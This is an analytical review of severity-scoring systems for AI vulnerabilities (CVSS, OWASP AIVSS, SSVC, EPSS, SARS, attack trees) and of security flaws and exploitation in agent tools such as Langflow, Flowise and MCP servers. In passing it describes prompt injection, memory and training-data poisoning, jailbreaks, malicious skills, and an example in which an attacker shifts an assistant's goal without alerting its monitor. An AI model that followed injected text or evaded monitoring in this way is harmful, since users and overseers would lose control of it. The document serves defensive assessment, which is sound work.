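Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, collected 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection and poisoned training data. Three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) scored every attack under CVSS and three other systems. The researchers averaged the answers and corrected the models when they misinterpreted a metric.

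Of the CVSS metrics, only Attack Complexity varied much across the 56 attacks. Attack Vector was Network for 55 of them, and most needed no privileges or user interaction. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that existing scoring systems can't rank such attacks properly and that language models need their own.

But the final scores varied more than this suggests. The eight poisoning and backdoor attacks scored from 5.3 to 9.3 under CVSS, and the black-box jailbreaks, which need no access to the model's internals, scored from 5.4 to 8.2. Attack Vector may also be nearly constant because people use most language models over the internet.

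The scoring method has weaknesses too. To check it, the researchers had the models score nine old CVEs, and the combined answers matched the official CVSS vector for seven. The newest of these CVEs has a 2019 number, so the models may have memorized the vectors. The results also contain at least one error. Four jailbreaks have the same vector, which gives a score of 7.5, but the paper lists one of them at 7.1.

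*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) scored threats from a literature review with both CVSS 3.1 and the OWASP Risk Rating, an older method that rates factors of likelihood and impact from 0 to 9. Six threats were rated Critical under the Risk Rating and none under CVSS. Nine threats had the same CVSS vector and a score of 7.6. The Risk Rating's finer scale did little to separate these nine, giving them only three different values, from 19.1 to 21.9 out of a possible 81.

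The Risk Rating also produced some odd labels. One threat with a value of 24.4 was High while another with 33.1 was Medium, because the method sorts likelihood and impact into levels separately before combining them. Moia and colleagues describe all their scores as interpretations, not exact measurements.

Both studies mostly cover attacks on models. CVSS works better for coding flaws in frameworks, which get a wider range of scores. The case for a new scoring system is therefore stronger for attacks that work through the model than for coding flaws such as a missing password check.

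### How AIVSS works

Huang (2026) announced the current version of OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on March 19, 2026, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS takes a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database and email the results to a competitor.

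The assessor rates ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1. These are the two ends of each scale:

| Factor | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | The agent acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful, such as cloud administration |
| Language | Structured input only | Prompts directly drive planning and tool use |
| Context | The agent ignores its surroundings | Many outside signals drive its decisions |
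| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary widely, with weak safeguards |
| Opacity | Logs explain every decision | No one can trace why the agent acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | The agent takes on different roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | The agent works alone | Complex coordination with other agents |
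| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | The agent can change its tools or write and run code |

Autonomy and persistence are two of the things that CVSS leaves out. The list has no factor for whether harm can be undone.

The formula is:

AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

- B is the CVSS 4.0 score. AIVSS doesn't accept version 3.1 scores, so someone has to reassess any flaw that has only one of those.
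- F is the sum of the ten factors, from 0 to 10.
- T is the threat multiplier. It is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97.
- M is the mitigation factor. It is 1.00 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that someone has tested. The default is 1.00.

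The term 10 − B is the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum, and the agent's capabilities add part of that gap to the score. The assessor rounds the result to the nearest tenth and uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

OWASP sets the default threat multiplier high because it sees little difference between a demonstration and a real attack. Attackers can often write a prompt injection in ordinary language, and AI systems can turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit.

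### The example that rises from 2.1 to 7.1

In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers, without alerting the monitoring system. The CVSS 4.0 vector has High attack complexity, Active user interaction, and Low harm to confidentiality and integrity, which gives a score of 2.1.

Six factors get a 1: language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification. Autonomy gets 0.5 and the other three get 0, so F is 6.5. The calculation is:

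1. Room above the base score = 10 − 2.1 = 7.9
2. Uplift = 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
3. AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

AIVSS moves the finding from Low to High, but this depends on two doubtful judgements. One is OWASP's choice of Active user interaction, made because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue". In CVSS, this metric covers only people other than the attacker, so the value should be None. That correction raises the base score from 2.1 to 6.3 and the AIVSS score to 8.6. AIVSS then adds 2.3 points instead of 5.0, so more than half of the original increase came from a base score that was too low.

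The tool-misuse example seems to contain the same mistake, since its vector also sets user interaction to Active although only the attacker takes part. Changing it to None raises the base score from 9.4 to 10.0, so AIVSS cannot raise it further. One of the models in Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study made the same error with this metric, and the researchers corrected it.

The 1 for self-modification is also doubtful. OWASP gave this score because the agent "updates its own goal state", but its scale reserves a 1 for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or can generate or run code. Changing this factor to 0.5 and keeping the original base score gives 6.7, which is Medium, so a half-point change in one of the ten factors can change the severity band.

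### What the formula does to other scores

AIVSS gives all flaws in a capable agent similar scores. If F is 8 and the other settings keep their defaults, the formula reduces to 7.76 + 0.224 × B, so a one-point difference in CVSS changes the AIVSS score by less than a quarter of a point. No finding can score below 7.8, and any flaw with a CVSS score of 5.4 or more becomes Critical.

The mitigation factor moves the whole range down:

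| Defences (F = 8, T = 0.97) | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or none | 7.8 (High) | 10.0 (Critical) |
| Partial | 6.4 (Medium) | 8.3 (High) |
| Strong | 5.2 (Medium) | 6.7 (Medium) |

With strong defences, every flaw in this agent is rated Medium, whether it exposes one harmless setting or gives an attacker control of the whole server. The severity band depends much more on the agent and its defences than on the flaw.

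The lower end of the range is also strange. With F at 6.5, as in OWASP's example, a base score of 0 gives an AIVSS score of 6.3. A CVSS score of 0 means the flaw does no harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, so there may be nothing to fix.

The final score can be lower than the CVSS score, which OWASP calls the "baseline risk floor", because the mitigation factor multiplies the whole sum, including the CVSS score. The tool-misuse example has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an F of 9. It scores 9.9 without defences, 8.2 with partial ones and 6.6 with strong ones, so even partial defences take it below 9.4. It is reasonable for good defences to lower a score, but that makes "floor" the wrong word for the CVSS score.

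Evidence of real attacks has surprisingly little effect on the score. If attackers were already using the technique in the 2.1 example, its score would rise only from 7.1 to 7.2. If the flaw were purely theoretical, the score would fall to 4.7.

All ten of OWASP's examples end up High or Critical:

| Severity | Examples under CVSS 4.0 | Examples under AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
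| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

In these examples, AIVSS barely changes the order in which a team should fix its findings, although OWASP says it can change that order significantly. Cascading failures and identity impersonation swap places, two findings that tied at 9.4 under CVSS get slightly different scores, and the rest keep their CVSS order.

The score may also count some harm twice. OWASP tells assessors to include every system the agent can reach when they rate harm to subsequent systems in CVSS, and the Tools and Multi-agent factors then raise the score for much the same reason. All ten factors have equal weight, although OWASP lists which matter most for each type of risk.

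It isn't always clear whose capabilities the factors describe. In the example of a deepfake used to extort a chief executive, the ratings describe the attacker's agent, which the victim can't reconfigure.

AIVSS can give two installations of the same framework different scores, which a base score can't. The first PraisonAI flaw scores 6.9 under CVSS 4.0, and attackers have tried to exploit it, so T is 1.00. Its AIVSS score is 7.5 for a very limited agent with an F of 2 and 9.4 for a capable agent with an F of 8. But an operator can get a similar result from CVSS's environmental metrics, which can raise the flaw's score to 9.3 for a powerful agent.

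### OWASP's answers to these problems

OWASP acknowledges that its scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank findings but the distances between them have no fixed meaning. It therefore tells users not to average scores and to treat all scores within a band as equal. This is sensible advice for any severity score, but seven of the ten examples are in the same band, so a team that follows it can't rank those seven.

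OWASP also says that some of its numbers are provisional. The contributors agreed on 0.67 as the lowest mitigation factor and intend to adjust it when organisations report how well their defences work. Until then, the value is an informed guess, which is reasonable for a version 0.8.

If the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises restricting the agent by reducing its autonomy, removing tools, shortening its memory or adding human oversight. It says patching the flaw alone won't reduce the risk much. This is good advice for prompt injection, which no patch fully prevents.

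The advice is wrong for many ordinary coding errors. For example, adding the missing password check to PraisonAI stops attackers from getting in that way, no matter how capable the agent is.

The list of factors may be more useful than the score. A developer who sees that an agent has long-term memory, broad tool access and no human approval step already knows what to restrict.

### SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a number. *Blueprint Stakeholder Specific Vulnerability Categorization*, a guide from a US national laboratory, justifies using it on the grounds that a CVSS score doesn't make clear what to do.

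SSVC wasn't made for AI. It has different decision trees for different roles, and the best known is the one CISA made for governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* lists the five values the user needs: whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, its technical impact, whether an attack can be automated, how much the organisation's mission depends on the affected system, and the possible effect on public well-being.

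SecurityWeek summarises the four possible outcomes:

- Track: update on the normal schedule.
- Track*: update on the normal schedule, but watch the flaw more closely.
- Attend: involve supervisors and update sooner than normal.
- Act: involve senior leaders and update as soon as possible.

#### A Langflow flaw in CISA's tree

CVE-2025-3248 was a flaw in Langflow, a visual builder for agents. Versions before 1.3.0 let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in. The flaw scores 9.8 under CVSS 3.1. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2025) reported in June that attackers were using it to launch denial-of-service attacks.

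MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248*, the official record, includes CISA's answers to the first three questions. The operator has to supply the rest:

1. Exploitation is active.
2. The attack can be automated.
3. The technical impact is total, since the attacker controls the software.
4. The operator judges the effect on its mission and on public well-being, which CISA's tree combines into one rating of low, medium or high. If the rating is low, the outcome is Attend. If it is medium or high, the outcome is Act.

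A company with a spare Langflow server for experiments would probably reach Attend. A hospital that uses Langflow to sort urgent messages from patients would reach Act. The tree therefore gives different results for two installations with the same CVSS score of 9.8.

CISA's answers also changed over time. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* shows that CISA first recorded no exploitation and an attack that couldn't be automated. Those answers lead to Track for most organisations and Track* for those with a high mission rating. On May 5, 2025, CISA changed both answers and added the flaw to its KEV catalogue. The new answers were still in place when the record in GCVE (2025) was updated in October 2026.

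The change in exploitation status reflected new evidence, but the change in automation is harder to explain. The attack was a web request to a server that required no password, so a program could have sent it from the start. SSVC therefore also depends on judgement, and two analysts could answer its questions differently.

SSVC can also react late. The CVE record appeared on April 7, four weeks before CISA listed the flaw as exploited. Until then, CISA's answers supported a routine update, while the CVSS score of 9.8 correctly suggested urgency. Attackers tried to exploit the PraisonAI flaw within hours, so waiting for evidence of attacks can be risky.

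#### SSVC for attacks on models

SSVC did not separate attacks on models very well in Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study. They used SSVC's decision tree for software suppliers, whose outcomes are Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-cycle and Immediate. They rated exploitation as "proof of concept" for 53 of the 56 attacks, as expected for attacks taken from research papers. Of the 24 white-box jailbreaks, model-inference attacks and poisoning attacks, 19 came out Immediate and five Scheduled.

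An SSVC software package includes a decision tree for AI, *AI/LLM Triage* (2025). Its inputs are whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, who is using the tree, and the type of attack. If attackers are actively using prompt injection against an application, the outcome is to fine-tune the application's guardrails, with Medium priority. The priority is the same when only a proof of concept exists.

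For active misuse of tools, the tree's advice to the application's developer is to retrain the model, which most developers can't do if they rent the model from another company. The tree doesn't account for what the agent can reach or how much harm the agent could do. The package contains no evidence that anyone has tested the tree.

OWASP is working on an SSVC method for agents and intends it for use with AIVSS. A useful decision tree would probably have to include the agent's tools and credentials, since those determine much of the harm.

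### EPSS

Strobes' *CVE-2025-3248*, a security company's entry on the Langflow flaw, describes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) score as the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, based on data about real threats. The score does not measure how much damage an attack would do.

In July 2025, OpenCVE listed an EPSS score of about 0.93 for the Langflow flaw, which means about a 93% chance of exploitation within a month. CISA had confirmed attacks more than two months earlier, so the score is weak evidence that EPSS can predict exploitation. The score from April, before CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue, would be a better test.

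To get an EPSS score, the operator only has to look up the CVE. EPSS therefore can't score a flaw that has no CVE, such as the ones Aonan Guan found in three agents on GitHub. It also estimates whether attackers will use a flaw anywhere, not whether they will attack a particular company, so a flaw gets the same score in an agent with access to a bank's payment system as in one on a student's laptop.

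People can check EPSS forecasts against what happens. If EPSS gives each flaw in a large group a 10% chance of being exploited within the next month, about a tenth of them should be exploited in that time if the forecasts are accurate. No such check exists for an AIVSS score of 7.1, because it doesn't predict any particular event.

### SkillVetBench

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, score agent skills, the add-on files that teach an agent a task. A language model reads a skill's instructions, code and configuration and gives it both a CVSS 4.0 vector and a Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS). The model rates five properties from 0 to 3:

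- Instruction fidelity risk (IFR): how easily outside text can change what the skill does.
- Data gravity (DG): how sensitive the data is.
- Action irreversibility (AI): whether anyone can undo the skill's actions.
- Blast radius (BR): how many people or systems the harm could reach.
- Chain amplification (CA): how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others.

The formula is SARS = (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) / 2.7, which ranges from 0 to 10. Hossain and colleagues chose the weights themselves and report that using equal weights instead makes little difference.

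One example scored with SARS is a skill that searches a user's mailbox and deletes matching messages. The user's text goes straight into the instruction (IFR 3), mail contains personal data (DG 2), the deletion is permanent (AI 3), the harm stays within one mailbox (BR 1), and other skills could combine with it to steal data (CA 2). The result is 19.5 / 2.7 = 7.2, or High. Unlike CVSS and AIVSS, SARS records whether the harm is reversible.

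Hossain and colleagues argue that SARS reveals dangers that CVSS misses. They publish average ratings for each type of malicious skill, from which one can calculate average SARS scores:

| Main problem in the skill | Average SARS | Average CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| Command injection | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Privilege abuse | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Prompt injection | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Unsafe file operations | 5.2 | 2.6 |
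| Data exposure | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Supply chain | 5.1 | 2.3 |

Like AIVSS, SARS mostly raises the scores. The order of the types stays almost the same, and the gap between the top and bottom types shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.5. Individual skills may differ more than these averages show.

On the project's public leaderboard, 48 of 1,299 evaluations have a High or Critical rating under SARS, compared with 164 under CVSS.

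The CVSS scores themselves are questionable. CVSS rates a flaw, but Hossain and colleagues apply it to a whole skill, including harm the skill could do by design. The model gave a skill for controlling a Windows desktop a score of 10.0, with a vector indicating that attackers were already exploiting it. The model had read only the skill's files, so it could not confirm this.

#### How well the model detects malicious skills

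Hossain and colleagues tested their detection system on 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills. They report that it found all the malicious ones without a false alarm. But they also give its precision as 96%, which would mean about three false alarms, so one of the figures must be wrong.

The results depended heavily on the model. Detection ranged from 35% with Mixtral-8x7B to 95% with Qwen2.5-32B, and the average SARS score ranged from 1.74 to 5.57. These models are fairly small and now old, and newer ones may agree more closely. Until someone tests this, a SARS score means little unless the reader knows which model produced it.

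The test also checked only whether the system could recognise a malicious skill, not whether a skill scored 8 is more dangerous than one scored 6.

### Scoring a whole system with attack trees

Nagaraja and Bahsi respond to Mansour Bahar and Wazan's finding by scoring complete attack paths instead of single attacks. They tried this on a model of a healthcare assistant, with a separate tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with treatment, leaking patient records and making the service unavailable.

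Each step in a tree gets the CVSS 3.1 exploitability value of a similar published CVE. If no CVE fits, the analyst adapts one from a comparable attack. The values combine as follows:

- If the attacker can choose between several steps, the easiest one counts.
- If the attacker needs all of them, the hardest one counts.
- If one stage has to come before another, the harder stage counts.

The analyst adds the harm only once, at the goal. For example, suppose an attacker has to take over a user's session (exploitability 2.8) and then plant a prompt (2.1) to reach patient records. The path's exploitability is 2.1, and high harm to confidentiality adds 3.6, so the score is 5.7.

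A team can use the method to compare defences before building the system. Multi-factor login raises the privileges an attacker needs, isolation raises attack complexity, and human review adds a user interaction requirement. Nagaraja and Bahsi also rate the cost of each defence from 1 to 4, so a team can look for low-cost measures that block several attack paths. Logging and alerts don't change the score, because they help after an attack has started.

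Some of the rules give odd results. A path with ten hard steps scores the same as a path with one, although an attacker is much less likely to complete it. Another rule sets the complexity of the second stage by a majority vote of the possible first steps, with a tie counting as High. If there is one easy way in, both stages are at 2.8 and harm to confidentiality is High, the path scores 6.5. Adding a second, difficult way in creates a tie and lowers the score to 5.3, although the attacker can ignore the new route. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie rule conservative, but it makes the system look safer.

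Nagaraja and Bahsi's method would also underrate the LangGraph chain that Porat found. It keeps the privilege requirement from the second step's CVE, although the SQL injection made those privileges unnecessary. The chain could therefore score at most 7.2, compared with 8.8 under FIRST's rule.

### What each system needs and how well tested it is

| System | What the user has to know | Result | Evidence so far |
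|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | How the attack works and what it harms | Severity from 0 to 10 | Experts ranked groups of vectors, but studies of version 3.1 found frequent disagreement between scorers |
| AIVSS 0.8 | A CVSS 4.0 score, ten facts about the agent, known exploits and defences | Severity from 0 to 10 | Ten worked examples by OWASP |
| SSVC (CISA's tree) | Evidence of attacks, technical impact, and the importance of the system | One of four actions | CISA uses it for real CVEs, but its answers can change or come late |
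| EPSS | The CVE number | Probability of exploitation within 30 days | Anyone can compare the forecasts with later attacks |
| SARS | The skill's files and a language model to read them | Risk from 0 to 10 | A detection test on 100 skills, with no test of severity |
| Attack trees | The system's design, possible attack paths and similar CVEs | A score for each path | One healthcare case study |

The systems made for AI assess what an agent can do better than CVSS does, but there is little evidence that their scores are more accurate. OWASP and Hossain and colleagues give no results on whether different people would rate the same agent similarly. AIVSS requires ten more judgements than CVSS, so raters have more chances to disagree. It also squeezes scores together, which could hide disagreement. If two people gave a capable agent the same factor ratings but their CVSS scores differed by two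 points, their AIVSS scores would differ by less than half a point.

Researchers could fairly easily test AIVSS the way Wunder and colleagues tested CVSS. They could give a few dozen assessors the same descriptions of agents and flaws, ask for AIVSS and CVSS 4.0 scores, and repeat the exercise some months later. Finding out whether a high score predicts real damage would take longer, because someone would first have to collect records of attacks on agents and the damage they caused.

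## What do the results say about the maturity of AI tooling security?

A long list of known flaws doesn't settle whether software is mature, because thoroughly tested software also has a long list. Maturity is easier to judge from things an outsider can check:

- Does a fresh installation start with safe settings?
- Does the software ask for a login wherever strangers can reach it?
- Can a researcher report a flaw privately, and does the project publish it afterwards?
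- How soon does a fix arrive, and does it work?
- Do flaws of the same kind keep returning?
- Have independent auditors examined the code and published their results?

AI tools do worst on default settings and repeated flaws. Their record on fixing flaws is mixed, and some of the most heavily audited projects do fairly well.

### Defaults and logins

Langflow, the visual builder for agents, shows how long an unsafe default can last. Version 1.12.8 still logged visitors in as superusers by default, without asking for a password. A description in the code warned that the setting "should only be used in development environments", according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). Version 1.13.0 turned automatic login off on October 22, 2026, more than 17 months after CISA first listed a Langflow flaw as exploited.

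Defaults are improving, but often only after someone has shown the harm. LangChain and CrewAI tightened theirs after researchers reported flaws. PraisonAI has made some progress too. Clark notes that its newer server accepts connections only from its own machine by default and can require a key. But the sample configuration for deploying the API server opened it to the network with authentication off and didn't warn the operator.

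Many MCP servers have weak logins or none. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched certificate logs, package registries and other public sources for MCP servers on the internet, confirmed 640 and tested 414 of them in July 2026. Of the servers tested, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a standard login method that the protocol treats as optional.

Some of the 92% used API keys or fixed tokens instead, so not all of them were open to everyone. In one scan, Padilla found that anyone could call the tools of 106 out of 464 servers (23%) without credentials. Some of these may be open on purpose, for instance to offer public documentation. But many of the fixed tokens in Padilla's vulnerability reports were empty or easy to guess, so the share of servers open in practice may be higher than 23%.

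### Reporting and fixing

More than a third of the AI companies in Piao and colleagues' study had no public channel for reporting flaws. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched the NVD for "MCP" and manually selected the 35 of 116 records that concerned open-source MCP servers. They found another 18 valid reports in the public issue trackers of 100 popular servers. About a third of the 53 cases were therefore reported in a public tracker, where attackers could read them too.

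Maintainers fixed 41 of the 53 flaws, on average 37.3 days after the first public report. Shi and colleagues call the response slow, although they don't compare it with the response in other kinds of software. The average isn't directly comparable to the 90 days that Padilla gives maintainers before publishing, because those days pass before the flaw is public.

The 12 unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the study's data collection ended. Maintainers had replied about nine of them but not about the other three.

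Four of the 41 fixes left the flaw exploitable. One of these was for Markdownify, a tool that converts web pages to text, which outsiders could use to reach addresses inside a private network. A contributor added a check on the address, but a user pointed out that attackers could still bypass it. Fixes were also fairly large, changing an average of 204 lines in three files, so a small project may struggle to make them quickly.

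Some larger projects do better. In *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, Costa checked 261 advisories for the seven AI packages with the most advisories, and 250 named a fixed version. But projects often publish an advisory only once they have a fix, so this figure probably overstates the share of reported flaws that get fixed. A fix may also be incomplete, as PraisonAI's was. IBM, which handles vulnerability reports for Langflow, describes one of the flaws it disclosed in October as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control".

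### Recurring flaws

Since April 2025, Langflow has had at least five flaws that let strangers run code on the server without logging in:

- CVE-2025-3248, which CISA listed as exploited in May 2025.
- CVE-2026-33017, in a public function for building workflows. CISA listed it in March 2026, according to Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*.
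- CVE-2026-9198, which CISA listed in August. It affected default installations, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*.
- CVE-2026-0768, which attackers had begun to exploit by September 1, as reported by Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*.
- CVE-2026-110186, which IBM disclosed in October with a score of 9.8.

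Langflow runs Python code by design, because its users write code when they build agents. Each flaw let someone without an account run code too. After the 2025 report, the developers might have found some of the later flaws themselves if they had checked every route to code execution.

Attackers have tried to exploit three flaws in Flowise, another visual builder. One could let an attacker run JavaScript code, another could let them run operating system commands, and the third could let them upload any file (The Hacker News, 2026). The flaws' CVSS scores range from 8.9 to 10.0.

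Shi and colleagues studied 53 flaws in MCP servers, of which 27 were command injections. In all, 43 (81%) came from passing untrusted input to a sensitive operation without an adequate check, a group that also includes path traversal and similar mistakes. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) also finds command injection and path traversal among the most common types, and rates most cases High or Critical.

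Both studies began with nearly the same number of CVE records from February 2026, 116 and 119. Shi and colleagues kept 35, while the other team kept only 24, even though it also included MCP clients and development kits. Researchers evidently disagree about what counts as an MCP flaw, so small differences between such totals mean little.

### Independent audits

Agent frameworks have had plenty of outside attention, but much of it came from researchers who chose their own targets. They usually publish the flaws they find but seldom list the parts they found sound, so readers can't tell how much of the code remains unchecked. A commissioned audit with a published scope and a retest after the fixes would be more informative. Perplexity commissioned an audit from Trail of Bits, but it covered a finished browser, not a framework.

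Research on MCP servers has grown quickly. In March, *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) reported no known systematic study of code-level flaws in public open-source servers. In August, Padilla cited an automated analysis of 39,884 code repositories.

Padilla's own study tested live servers. Its tool, Corvus, has 34 test modules and gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100. Padilla reviewed every finding that scored 70 or more by hand and confirmed the serious ones with a working demonstration. This produced 68 advisories. Corvus had flagged 275 combinations of a server and a type of flaw, not counting login problems, which is about four times the number of advisories. Some of these may have been false alarms, and others may have been minor or had the same cause on several servers.

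Only one person did the manual review, and some of the evidence is indirect. In one case, Padilla inferred that a server had contacted an internal cloud address because its reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. When the study appeared, 49 of the 68 advisories were still confidential, so other researchers couldn't check them.

Of the 464 servers found in one scan, 193 were gone three days later. Padilla sees this as a sign that developers deploy servers without a security review. The disappearances may only show that many of the servers were short-lived experiments, but those could still have exposed real data while they were running.

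Agent skills are harder to audit because the danger may be in plain-language instructions. Hossain and colleagues report that the best conventional scanner they compared missed 15% of malicious skills, and that another tool detected none of the nine skills that poison an agent's memory. Their own system checks skills without running them.

The false-alarm test covered only 22 harmless skills. Even if the system raised no false alarms on them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 13% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 150 skills in a collection of 1,200 harmless ones. The public leaderboard is therefore a weak basis for estimating how many skills are dangerous.

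### Probes, attempts and break-ins

Reports of "exploitation" can refer to a scanner checking whether a flaw is present, an attacker trying and failing to use it, or an attacker breaking into a real victim's system. Security companies often see only probes and attempts, because they watch decoy servers and network traffic.

Clark's team at the security company Sysdig recorded a scanner probing PraisonAI. The scanner sent two bursts of about 70 requests, each lasting about 50 seconds. It looked first for files that any website might expose by mistake, and then for agent software. It only listed the agents, which was enough to confirm that the flaw could be exploited.

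Databases differ on whether this flaw has been exploited. The record in GCVE (2026) includes both CISA's assessment that only a proof of concept existed and another catalogue's entry marking the flaw as exploited. CISA made its assessment on May 8, three days before the probe, so the two entries may reflect what was known at different times.

Clark also warns that a request exploiting this flaw looks the same in PraisonAI's logs as a legitimate one. An operator might not notice a break-in, so a lack of reported victims would be weak evidence that there are none.

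#### Langflow

The evidence of attacks is much stronger for Langflow. By October 30, 2026, CISA's KEV catalogue listed six of its flaws. The catalogue includes flaws that attackers have exploited or tried to exploit, but not those they have only scanned for. CISA added one of the six, CVE-2026-55255, in July, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026). Attackers also launched denial-of-service attacks through CVE-2025-3248, which suggests that they had taken control of real servers.

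Attacks on CVE-2026-33017 began within about 20 hours of the advisory, although no one had published attack code. Particle.news' *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow RCE to KEV, Sets April 8 Deadline* reports that the attackers then stole files containing keys. This was a serious compromise if the files came from companies' servers, but the attackers may have gained nothing if the servers were researchers' decoys.

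Another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33497, lets an outsider read the secret key Langflow uses to sign login tokens, and so pose as an administrator. CrowdSec, a security company that collects attack reports from its users' machines, describes attempts to exploit the flaw from 275 internet addresses in late August, five months after the advisory (*CVE-2026-33497*, 2026). CrowdSec can't confirm that any attempt succeeded. Many of the addresses belonged to Amazon's cloud in Dublin, so a few people may have controlled most of them.

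The delay may also have been shorter than five months, because CrowdSec released its detection rule for this flaw only on August 3 and could easily have missed earlier attempts. An operator who was attacked before updating also has to replace the signing key, because an attacker who stole the old one could keep using it.

Attackers also target other AI tools. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA updated its list of exploited vulnerabilities in September to include a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different language models.

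#### Flowise

Flowise released a fix for CVE-2025-59528, its flaw scored 10.0, in September 2025. The CVE record in GCVE (2025) dates from September 22. VulnCheck saw the first attacks in April 2026, more than six months after the fix. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* reports that they came from a single IP address and reached VulnCheck's Canary network, a set of decoys. SecurityWeek accurately calls them exploitation attempts.

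VulnCheck also counted between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise installations on the public internet. This count covers all the installations an attacker could reach, whether or not they still had the flaw. Operators of any that were still vulnerable had failed to install an available update for half a year, so the remaining exposure reflects their security practices as well as Flowise's.

### What the advisory counts show

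Costa counted advisories for Python software. She works for Safety, a company that sells a vulnerability database and other security software. She took all 1,352 advisories that GitHub had reviewed for packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, from January to June 2026. She left out withdrawn advisories and sorted the rest into three groups:

| Group | Advisories | High or Critical | Most common weaknesses |
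|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools | 347 | 71% | Path traversal, missing authorization |
| Web applications and frameworks | 160 | 40% | Cross-site scripting, information exposure |
| Everything else | 845 | 46% | Path traversal, server-side request forgery |

AI tools accounted for 16% of advisories in January and 34% in June. Outside AI, 45% of advisories were High or Critical. Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models, had 78 advisories, the most of any package, followed by PraisonAI's main package with 76. Django, a long-established web framework, had 16.

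PraisonAI and its two sister packages had 120 advisories, 38 of which appeared on a single day. PraisonAI and Open WebUI together account for 57% of the AI total. Costa therefore repeated the count without PraisonAI, and monthly AI advisories still rose from 16 to 47, spread over 20 projects. The gap in severity also remains but is smaller. Since 83% of PraisonAI's advisories were High or Critical, the share for the other AI tools works out to about 65%.

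"AI tools" is a broader category than agent frameworks. It includes vLLM, which runs models, and MLflow, which tracks machine-learning experiments, but it leaves out tools written in other languages, such as Flowise.

Costa found that 20% of the AI advisories had no CVE, compared with 10% of the others. This finding helps Safety's business, because the company advertises that its database includes flaws without CVEs. But GitHub's advisories are public, so anyone can check the count.

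### Other explanations for the counts

Less secure software is only one possible reason for so many severe advisories. Each of the other explanations would need a different test:

| Explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| More scrutiny | The same auditors spend equal time on AI tools and on other packages of similar size and age |
| AI-assisted discovery | Advisories record how the finder discovered each flaw |
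| Popularity | Researchers compare projects with similar numbers of users |
| Inflated scores | The same assessors re-score a mixed sample of flaws from both groups |
| Better disclosure | Researchers compare the security fixes in each project's code history with its advisories |

Scrutiny clearly explains part of PraisonAI's total. Its advisories came in bursts, and several trace a flaw through the code in the same style, which suggests a systematic audit. The code already contained the flaws, though, and scrutiny explains only why they were found when they were.

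The range of affected versions can show how old a flaw is. IBM says the flaws it disclosed in October are in every Langflow release since 1.0.0. If that is right, the 2026 advisories don't show that Langflow's code got worse that year. But such ranges can be too broad. A public testing module for one of these flaws lists only versions 1.5.0 to 1.11.4.

AI-assisted discovery may have raised the number of advisories for all kinds of software, but if it had raised them all by the same proportion, the share for AI tools would have stayed at 16%. It could explain the doubling of that share only if people used it more on AI tools than on other packages, or if it worked better on AI tools. Costa couldn't tell from the advisories whether AI had helped find PraisonAI's flaws.

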